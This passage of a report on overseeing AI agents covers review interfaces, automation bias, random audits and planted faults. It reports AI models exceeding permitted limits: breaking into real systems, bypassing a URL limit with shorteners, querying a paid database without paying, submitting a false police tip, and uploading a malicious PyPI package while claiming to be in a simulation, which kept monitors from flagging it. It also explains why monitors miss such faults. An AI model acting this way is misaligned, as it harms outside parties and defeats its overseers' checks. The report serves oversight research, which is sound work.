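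| 4. Check the outside system | Looks at the account, file or website itself | The billing system lists 68 overdue invoices |
| 5. Read the justification | Compares the agent's account with the findings so far | The agent "checked" the spreadsheet, but only against its own list |

The riskiest claim is the one that would do the most harm if it were false. A different claim triggered the flag in this run, but the riskiest claim is that the list is complete, because both the reminders and the total depend on it.

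Experiments have tested parts of this sequence, but not the whole. A small study gives some support to listing the requirements. Committing to a judgement first has more support, although the results conflict. Opening well-organised evidence seems to make reviews faster, but two small trials did not establish that it makes them more accurate. Leaving the justification until last is supported by experiments in which people followed wrong answers and explanations. The reason for checking the outside system is that an agent's log can be wrong, as in the pizza order, but no experiment like these supports that step.

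### What people miss when they have the whole trace

The most direct evidence on reviewing agents comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, which included the pizza order, participants used Magentic-UI with its standard trace. They ran three tasks at once, because people who use agents expect to do other work while they wait.

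| Task | Wrong results | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart didn't match the log |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the price of a child's ticket |

These figures cover the person and the agent together, so they include mistakes that the agent made and the person failed to correct. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Only two of the 12 realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. One found out because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the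 right moment.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. That habit doesn't catch a guessed ticket price, because the resulting total looks as believable as a correct one. Others saw a warning sign but didn't act on it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

People also disagreed about what counted as wrong. One person got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. That may be true for a person planning dinner, but a reviewer acts for someone else, which is one reason to start from the written instruction.

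### Flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built three kinds of summary of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A citation summary gave the answer in a short text with clickable phrases. The third design listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below these it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum pass wouldn't bring guests. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace was always available beside them.

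| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Sound outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best but also took longest, and participants who used it went back to the full trace more often. Some found the list confusing because it separated the evidence from the story of what the agent had done.

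The extra time matters in a busy queue. Suppose two reviewers have a combined ten hours a day and a tenth of the runs in their queue are faulty. At the speeds and detection rates in this study, they would review about 109 runs a day with the flowchart and about 72 with the list. They would miss a smaller share of the faulty runs they reviewed with the list, so they would find four or five a day with either format.

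The ranking is also uncertain, because each design came with its own tasks and only two of those had wrong outputs. The faults behind the list may have been easier to see. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers decided which tasks this was a correct answer for after collecting the answers but before analysing the results. A real interface should offer this option too, because "can't tell" is an honest verdict on many runs, and a reviewer who has to choose between "right" and "wrong" will probably choose "right".

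### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants accepted a wrong output, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical or that they would have done the same. The flowchart, which shows those steps most prominently, had the lowest detection rate.

But sound and faulty runs often follow the same steps. An agent that guesses the child's ticket price still visits a website, looks up prices, multiplies by four and subtracts, so a chart of its steps looks the same as if it had found the real price.

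A hypothetical example shows how little a reviewer can learn from such a chart. Suppose 10% of the runs in a queue are faulty, and the steps look reasonable in 90% of sound runs and 80% of faulty ones. Seeing reasonable steps lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. Suppose the reviewer instead looks for the page that shows the child's price, which exists in 95% of sound runs and 20% of faulty ones. Finding it lowers the chance of a fault to about 2%, and failing to find it raises the chance to 64%. Predicting what a sound result would show helps a reviewer choose evidence that better distinguishes sound runs from faulty ones.

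An unreasonable process is still informative. Several participants found real errors by noticing that a step was missing, for example that an agent never read the reviews its task depended on. A reviewer can therefore reject a run because of a bad process, but shouldn't treat a good-looking process as a reason to accept one.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a related danger, that reviewers may adopt the agent's framing of a problem and then check only whether the work fits it. Reviewers who ignore the agent's process also run into problems. The survey cites an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output alone. The agent never completed a full task, because the bugs were in the program's logic and different bugs could produce the same output.

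### The controlled trial

The interface in the third study combined the best parts of the earlier designs. It placed the list of requirements and assumptions below the full trace, and clicking on an item scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

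Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the outputs were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each task and could search the web freely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report accuracy for all outputs together, but their averages also imply how many wrong outputs people caught.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface |
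|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a sound output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two more sound outputs, while they caught the same number of wrong ones as before. The overall difference was 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or a moderate loss. The time saved is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

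The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted an output than when they rightly accepted one (3.64 against 5.05). A company could have used that difference to choose which approved runs to check again. With the new interface, the two figures were almost equal, so a reviewer's confidence no longer indicated which approvals might be wrong. The interval for the rise in confidence about wrong outputs runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, which barely excludes zero.

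Confidence also rose in the DiLLS experiment, but nobody could tell whether the increase was justified. In this study, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell that the increase was unjustified when the output was wrong.

All three studies were small, and all the participants worked at the same technology firm and had used agents before. The researchers made the new interface's highlights and requirement marks by hand, so an automated version might add errors. Many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. People checking dozens of runs a day would rarely do that.

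### How ticks and links raise confidence

The new interface showed a green tick whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't. The researchers designed it this way because a summariser that reads only the trace would often make the same mistake. But to a reviewer, a tick looks like the result of a separate check. One participant remarked that the system seemed completely confident because a tick can't show uncertainty.

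Links have a similar effect. Some participants treated the presence of a screenshot as enough evidence. One accepted a wrong output because the interface showed evidence for every criterion they thought of. Others checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed a fault elsewhere in the run. Participants also couldn't learn from the links whether the agent had overlooked a better source.

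A different research group found much the same pattern with a more elaborate form of evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an interface that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. This removes a lot of reading, because only about three of every 12 steps mattered for checking the answer in the 96 runs that the researchers examined by hand.

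Fourteen people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using either HANSEL or an ordinary display with source links. When they judged correctly, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. But they handled only 19 of 28 wrong answers correctly with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants used the pages to check the answer for themselves, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

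People also tended to stay with the evidence they were given. In half of the successful HANSEL reviews, participants never left the interface, compared with 5% for the ordinary display. That saves time when the software picks the right pages, but it missed 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence.

The same design can also expose missing evidence, though. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum, one agent answered from its own general knowledge and visited no page that supported the answer. An interface that displays "0 pages of evidence" shows the reviewer this lack of support, which a fluent paragraph would hide.

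Better labels could make ticks less misleading. The interface could show "agent reports done" in grey and use green only when separate software has confirmed the result in the outside system, with the source and time of that check beside it. No experiment discussed here has tested whether such labels would keep confidence in line with accuracy.

### Automation bias

These results fit broader research on overreliance, often called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as a reviewer does by believing the invoice agent's word "checked". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, which can happen when a reviewer deals with the three refused emails and looks no further.

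The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work. An interface that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to reject therefore pushes reviewers towards approval. A fairer design would ask for a sentence of explanation for either decision.

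How often people give in to wrong advice varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or 7% of all assessments. The AI was right in some of the 560, so the rate when its advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

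*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. They too made an identification before seeing the AI's advice. One group switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Reviewers can therefore be too suspicious as well as too trusting, and a company that measures only missed faults will overlook the sound runs its reviewers stop for no reason.

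The effect can be much stronger on difficult questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them a lot when the model was right, but it didn't help meaningfully when the model was wrong, and in those cases people adopted its wrong answer more than half the time. Flagged runs resemble these questions because software often flags a run when the agent was unsure.

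The researchers also had people answer smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. Their accuracy stayed close to what people achieved alone, whether the model was right or wrong. Hiding the answer protected people from the model's mistakes but also kept them from benefiting when it was right. This is a reason to delay the agent's justification instead of removing it, so the reviewer still gets any useful information it contains.

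Explanations deserve the same caution as answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one experiment in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong, and another in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions.

### When faults are rare

Half of the outputs in the controlled trial were wrong, and participants still missed 11 of 24. Most runs in a working queue are sound, and people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology.

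Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. The students knew the proportion in advance, so surprise doesn't explain the result. People seem to demand more evidence before answering "yes" when that answer is rarely right.

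Adding people doesn't always help. If each person recognises a target with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When each person misses 30% of targets, a majority vote of three misses about 22%. When each misses 51.1%, the vote misses about 51.6%. Majority voting makes the more common response even more likely. In the 10% condition most people missed the target, so larger groups of students did worse.

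At the strict threshold, the hypothetical fleet's queue contains 14 faulty runs among 89, or about 16%. At the miss rate from Microsoft's controlled trial, reviewers would recognise seven or eight of the 14, out of the fleet's 20 daily faults. The comparison is rough. Reading a trace involves deliberate reasoning, while judging a cell takes moments, so the prevalence effect may be weaker for traces. On the other hand, a reviewer of agents sees a fluent account that presents the run as sound, which the students did not have. Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

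Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. People also judged practice images with known answers and learned immediately whether they were right. When 20% of the practice images showed cancerous cells too, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the practice images did, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

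Another remedy was to ask how likely an image was to be cancerous instead of for a yes or no. With yes-or-no answers and 20% practice images, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The groups' probability estimates were systematically too low, but the researchers could correct them using the practice images. After correction, the groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones.

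An oversight team could borrow both ideas. Reviewers could practise on a balanced set of sound and faulty runs, and record "30% likely to be faulty" instead of clicking "approve". If half the past runs with that rating had turned out to be faulty, the company would know to look again. Nine opinions per run would be far too expensive for a whole fleet, but two or three might be affordable for the most damaging actions.

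### Committing to a judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance, usually by withholding the AI's recommendation until people have recorded their own judgement. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such designs reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the relevant line of the trace makes checking easier than a page of reasoning does.

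But commitment prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The pathology experts also recorded their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. That study had no group that saw the AI's estimate at the start, so it can't show whether committing first helped.

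Prompts that come after people have read the AI's work have even weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI model. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving final feedback, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

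People who named assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who named assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who got no prompt. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the experiment is poor evidence for either prompt. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so reviewers' ratings are a weak guide to what helps them.

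Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research the most effective forcing designs were often the most frustrating. A reviewer who must fill in a box for each of 100 runs a day will soon type the same words every time. It makes more sense to ask for a prediction only for severe actions, and for something specific, such as a number or a name, that the interface can later show beside the actual result. If the agent has sent 47 reminders, a prediction of "about 65 reminders" reveals a discrepancy that "I expect the task to be complete" would not.

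### A check from the subject matter

Making a good prediction takes knowledge of the work. Passi and Singh describe how the lead researcher in the fruit fly laboratory checked another kind of analysis, in which an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The researcher first looked at a simple graph of the front left and front right legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

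This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. The expected pattern comes from how flies walk, and many mistakes, such as plotting the wrong body part, would disrupt it. The pattern also gives the reviewer something specific to look for, unlike a long list of tool calls.

A second graph showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the cut-off between stance and swing and shading for the periods when the fly was walking. The stance and swing labels are meaningless when a fly is grooming or standing still, so the researcher could use the shading to check whether the agent had applied the rule only during walking.

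Both graphs can look right even when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without an error, the legs still alternate and the shading seems to be in the right place. To catch this, someone has to compare individual labels with the video.

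Other kinds of work have similar patterns. A company that usually has between 60 and 70 overdue invoices a month should be suspicious of a list of exactly 50. In a set of accounts, the opening balance plus the month's payments should equal the closing balance. The people who did the work before the agents took it over usually know these patterns, and the interface can show the pattern they name above the agent's summary on the review screen. Even if the pattern holds, the reviewer still has to open the evidence for the riskiest claim, because a list of 65 invoices could contain the wrong customers.

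## Finding what the summaries and flags leave out

Careful review helps only with the runs that reach a reviewer. At the strict threshold, the hypothetical fleet flags 89 of its 10,000 daily runs and leaves 9,911 unflagged, six of which are faulty. Some kinds of fault are especially likely to be among those six because summaries and flags are bad at showing them, and each kind has its own remedy. To estimate how many faults are still missed, a company can review a random sample of unflagged runs or plant faults of its own among the runs.

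### Sources nobody searched

A trace records what an agent did, so a reviewer can't drill down to a website the agent never visited. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant complained that citations made people follow the agent's path and gave them no way to check the answer against other sources. Another ranked the list of requirements first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. This participant thought the flowchart and citations, which left that out, suggested unfounded confidence.

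Failed searches are easy to show because they are in the tool log. Software can also list the search results that the agent saw but never opened. It can mark the ones where the agent read only the title or the search engine's AI-written summary, a habit that worried several participants. Finding a source that appeared in no search result requires an outside comparison. A second agent can get the same instruction without seeing the first agent's work, and the interface can then show any source that only one of them used. It is better to use a different model for the second agent, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same website.

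People who oversee agents can also overlook sources. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

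Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 traces in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent's search to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search had missed a set of traces. Staff found these traces in August while assembling records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The missed traces included a fourth break-in, from January.

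Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces, including many from work unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million traces that this pass selected. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

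A company can detect missing traces by checking the archive against a list that doesn't come from the search. If billing records show 10,000 runs in a day and the archive holds 9,700 traces, 300 are missing, even if the overview looks complete.

### Faults that look normal

Software that looks for unusual behaviour can't find a fault that every agent shares. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives a possible example. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, to block certain attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, got around the limit with free services that shorten addresses. A detector that compared these models with one another might have found nothing odd.

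Checking against the written limit would have worked better, since software can follow a short link and measure the address behind it. But someone has to know that the rule needs checking. One way to find such rules is to have someone who knows the work read a few ordinary, successful runs from start to finish each month.

Slow drift is hard to see because each week looks like the one before. Suppose a refund agent's average refund starts at €40 and grows by 1% a week. An alert goes off if a week's average is more than 10% above the average of the previous four weeks. Each week is only about 2.5% above that average, so the alert never goes off, and after a year the average refund is €67. An alert that compared each week with the original €40 would go off after ten weeks.

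A fixed baseline goes out of date, so it makes sense to keep both comparisons and have a person approve any change to the baseline.

Gradual improvement across versions can also hide a bad one. After the break-ins, Anthropic looked for "biased reasoning", its term for interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies continuing a task. This behaviour had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series, but Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying break-in, did unusually badly on tests for it. A chart of the overall trend should therefore also show each version separately.

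### Harmless steps that add up

A monitor that scores each interaction separately will miss a click farm like the one Sumers and colleagues describe, because a thousand individually harmless clicks give the user a violation rate of zero.

Running totals can help. A refund agent with a limit of €500 per refund could send twelve refunds of €450 to the same account, €5,400 in total, without exceeding its limit. A second limit on the weekly total per account would stop this, but running totals only work for amounts that somebody has thought to add up.

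Some combinations of steps can't be added up into a total. Search Engine Journal describes a state agency whose public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, a code that lets the page fetch its data. While working for an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 used one of these tokens to query the agency's database without paying the fee for the data. No step looks suspicious by itself, because an ordinary visitor's browser also loads the page, receives a token and fetches data.

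To recognise the fault, a monitor would have to read the whole run and know that the agency charges for the data. The summariser could help by answering the same question about every run: what did the agent obtain, and who gave it permission? "Unknown" would be a reasonable answer here and would give a reviewer something to investigate.

### The false police tip

An action can also have effects that never appear in the trace. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the form there and submitted it.

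The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, in which the supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page hadn't described any suspect, according to Search Engine Journal, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until then. They found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

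Anthropic said the incidents in its report, including this one, had minimal real-world impact, while the police called the delay unacceptable. Both positions are reasonable. This tip did little harm, but officials haven't explained why it went to spam, and nobody had set up the spam filter to oversee Claude. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic might have taken just as long to notice.

The run would have been hard to pick out with the signals discussed earlier. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The agent's job was to carry out tasks on web pages, so sending a form might not have looked surprising. Based on the trace, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says this reading may change. An agent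 in that position has no reason to report low confidence, and it could accurately have summarized the run as "Completed an example task on a tip form".

A severity rule would have been more likely to flag the message, because sending a message to an outside organisation is hard to undo. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* reports that Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

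Practice copies of websites are another option, but they can fail. In a different test, an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form because its practice copy hadn't loaded or the model had accidentally closed it.

An agent that works for customers often needs access to the real web. The company running it can keep a separate list of every form, message and upload that leaves the network, grouped by recipient. A reviewer who scanned the day's recipients would probably notice a site about unsolved murders. The company could also have its agents include a contact address in everything they send, so that recipients can report problems.

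### One fly for the whole group

A correct result can hide a fault in the method. According to Passi and Singh, an agent picked one fruit fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied its values for all the others in the group. The result passed the automatic check, but the laboratory called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An invented example with five flies per batch shows why the shortcut passed and how to catch it. In each batch, the agent uses the fly with the most data, whose speed is in bold.

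| Batch | Speeds of the flies (mm per second) | True average | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10, **11**, 12, 14 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 4, 9, 12, 15, **20** | 12 | 20 |

The agent would pass every time if the laboratory tested it only on batch A. Batch B exposes the shortcut, so test data should include cases where the likely shortcuts give wrong answers.

The laboratory could also ask for a number that the shortcut gets wrong even in batch A. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the flies differ, is 2 mm per second for the real flies in that batch, but zero for five copies of one fly. Software can check this without a reviewer. A company can apply the same idea elsewhere by requiring intermediate results, such as one row per fly or one line per invoice, as well as the final result.

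This only works if someone has written down which parts of the method matter. This laboratory's rule was to calculate per fly and then average, and an instruction to find only the group's average speed would have left that rule out.

### What random audits can show

The remedies so far address faults that somebody has thought of. A random audit is a full review of runs chosen at random from those that weren't flagged, so it can find a fault nobody expected. At the strict threshold, the hypothetical fleet's reviewers have time for 11 audits a day.

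Six faulty runs among 9,911 is about one in 1,650. The chance that 30 days of audits (330 runs) include at least one of them is:

**1 − (1 − 6/9,911)³³⁰ ≈ 18%**

With random audits, the reviewers would take 150 days on average to find their first fault, which is too slow to be useful for catching individual faults. The audits are meant to measure how many faults the flags miss, and 330 audits is a small sample even for that.

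Suppose none of the 330 runs audited in the month is faulty. If *m* faulty runs went unflagged each day, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*/9,911)³³⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 90. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out more than about 90 missed faulty runs a day, but it can't rule out 80. The real number is six. To rule out more than 20 a day, the reviewers would need about 1,500 audits with no faulty runs, which would take 135 days.

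Finding a faulty run can be just as misleading. A company that finds one in 330 audits would estimate that its flags miss about 30 a day, five times the real number. It should do more audits before rebuilding its detector.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise 70%, a clean month is compatible with almost 130 missed faulty runs a day. Audits are slower than other reviews because no flag shows reviewers where to look. If each audit took half an hour, the reviewers would manage two a day, and their chance of finding a fault in a month would be below 4%.

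### Sampling where the stakes are high

A company can get more from the same number of audits by focusing them on runs that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 9,911 unflagged runs involve large payments, deletions or private data, and these contain three of the six missed faults. The table compares a month of even sampling with a month in which eight of the 11 daily audits go to those 500 runs.

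| Measure over 30 days | Even sampling | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of high-stakes runs | 17 | 240 |
| Audits of other runs | 313 | 90 |
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 18% | 77% |
| Missed high-stakes faults a day that a clean month still allows | About 80 | About 6 |
| Other missed faults a day that a clean month still allows | About 90 | About 310 |

The company learns far more about the faults that could harm it most and less about the rest. This is usually worthwhile, but the company still needs to audit some of the other runs because it may be wrong about which ones are dangerous. For example, hardly anyone would have ranked an agent that invents example tasks for web pages among the most dangerous.

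Weighted sampling is also fairly safe if the company is wrong about where faults are common. If high-stakes runs were no more faulty than others, the chance of finding a fault would be the same 18% as with even sampling, and the faults found would more often be expensive ones.

Faults found in the two groups need to be weighted differently before they are added up. One fault found among the high-stakes runs suggests about two a day in that group, since the month's 240 audits there equal almost half of one day's runs. One fault found among the other runs suggests about 105 a day. A report that listed only "two faults found" would hide that difference.

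### Planting known faults

A planted fault is one that the company puts into the stream of runs to test its oversight. Because the company knows how many faults it has planted, it can calculate recall directly. If it plants two a day and its detector flags 42 of the 60 in a month, estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 80%. By contrast, a year of random audits would find only two or three missed faults.

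The planted runs have to look like real ones. A good method is to take a real request, change one thing, and let the agent continue. For the invoice task, the company could remove the second page of results from a copy of the billing system. The agent would then write its own spreadsheet and report, and the summariser would write its usual summary, so nothing in the text would reveal that the run was a test. The work has to take place in a copy because otherwise some customers would never get their reminders.

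Planted faults should also stay rare, because people recognise more targets when targets are common. Planting two a day raises the fleet's daily faulty runs from 20 to 22, but planting 20 would double them and probably make reviewers more alert than usual.

If the company puts a test fault straight into the review queue, it tests only the reviewers. A fault that enters at the start also tests the recording, the summary and the flags, and the company can see at which stage it was lost. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A good score for one component doesn't show that a warning will get through the other stages.

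The biggest risk is that planted faults resemble the ones the company already knows. Suppose the fleet has 20 faults a day. Twelve are of familiar kinds, and the detector catches 90% of them. The other eight are of new kinds, and it catches 40% of those. It therefore flags 14 of the 20, a recall of 70%, but a test whose planted faults all copy past incidents would measure recall at 90%.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests of new models. The tests now cover the four break-ins, but the company hadn't anticipated them. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

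When Anthropic replayed the incidents it tested, new monitors that read the agent's written reasoning caught all but the most serious one. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The monitors would have missed it because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and they accepted this as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

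A planted fault with a plain account of the agent's actions would never expose that weakness, so some planted runs should include a confident and plausible justification for the fault. It also helps to have the faults written by people who haven't worked on the detector, and to model new ones on every surprising fault found in a random audit.

A company can also stage a tempting situation to see whether the agent misbehaves, but this tests the agent rather than the oversight, and the results are harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations.

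Stored traces become more useful as monitors improve, because a company can run a new monitor over old work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports such a search through recent internal tests of unreleased models. The search found faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. The same document describes a new live monitor that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In testing, this monitor reliably caught replayed incidents, but Anthropic already knew about those incidents.

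### How many faults the whole process catches

Planting faults is one way to measure the success rate of each stage of oversight. Multiplying these rates gives the share of faults that the whole process catches. The table uses assumed rates for the hypothetical fleet.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Faulty runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The day's faulty runs | | 20 |
| The software flags the run | 70% | 14 |
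| The reviewer opens the evidence | 80% | 11.2 |
| The reviewer recognises the fault | 70% | 7.8 |

The reviewer catches about eight of the fleet's 20 daily faults, even though every stage works at least 70% of the time. The reviewer misses six because nothing flags them, about three from relying on the summary, and a little over three despite looking at the evidence.

The company has to measure each rate on the runs that reach that stage. If it measured recognition with obvious faults that never occur in its queue, the product of the rates would be too high.

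| Change | Faults caught a day | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 80% instead of 70% | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Open the evidence in 90% of cases instead of 80% | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognise 80% instead of 70% | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| All three changes | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| Open the evidence every time | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Flag every fault, or recognise every fault | 11.2 | 3.4 |

Adding ten percentage points to a stage's success rate helps most at the weakest stage, which here is either flagging or recognition. But even with a perfect detector, the company would still miss almost nine of the fleet's faults a day, so improving the flags alone would not be enough.

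The changes also differ in difficulty. Flagging 80% of faults would produce 116 flags a day, more than the two reviewers can open. Improving recognition wouldn't add flags, but it is hard, and the redesigned interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't do it. Getting reviewers to open the evidence gains slightly less and is probably the easiest change. For example, the interface could keep the "approve" button inactive until the reviewer has opened the evidence for the riskiest claim. Some reviewers would then open it without reading it, so the company should check that recognition doesn't fall.

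Whether better flagging or better recognition would help more depends on the real rates. If reviewers recognised only 54% of faults, as in the controlled trial, they would catch about six a day across the fleet. Raising recognition by ten percentage points would then catch 1.1 more faults a day, while raising flagging by the same amount would catch 0.9 more.

### A fair trial of an oversight interface

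Because recognition is so uncertain, a company considering a new interface should want a trial showing that people recognise more faults with it than with a plain log.

| Part of the trial | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Establish every fault beforehand, and include hidden kinds such as a wrong method with a right answer | Otherwise nobody can tell a good diagnosis from a wrong one |
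| Rarity | Make about 16% of the runs faulty, as in the fleet's queue | People search differently when half the runs are faulty |
| Time | Allow five hours for 50 runs | Reviewers have to decide where to spend their time |
| Comparison | Have everyone use both interfaces, on different runs and in random order | Differences between people or runs then don't favour either interface |
| Summaries | Let the software write them | Summaries that researchers correct by hand would flatter the interface |
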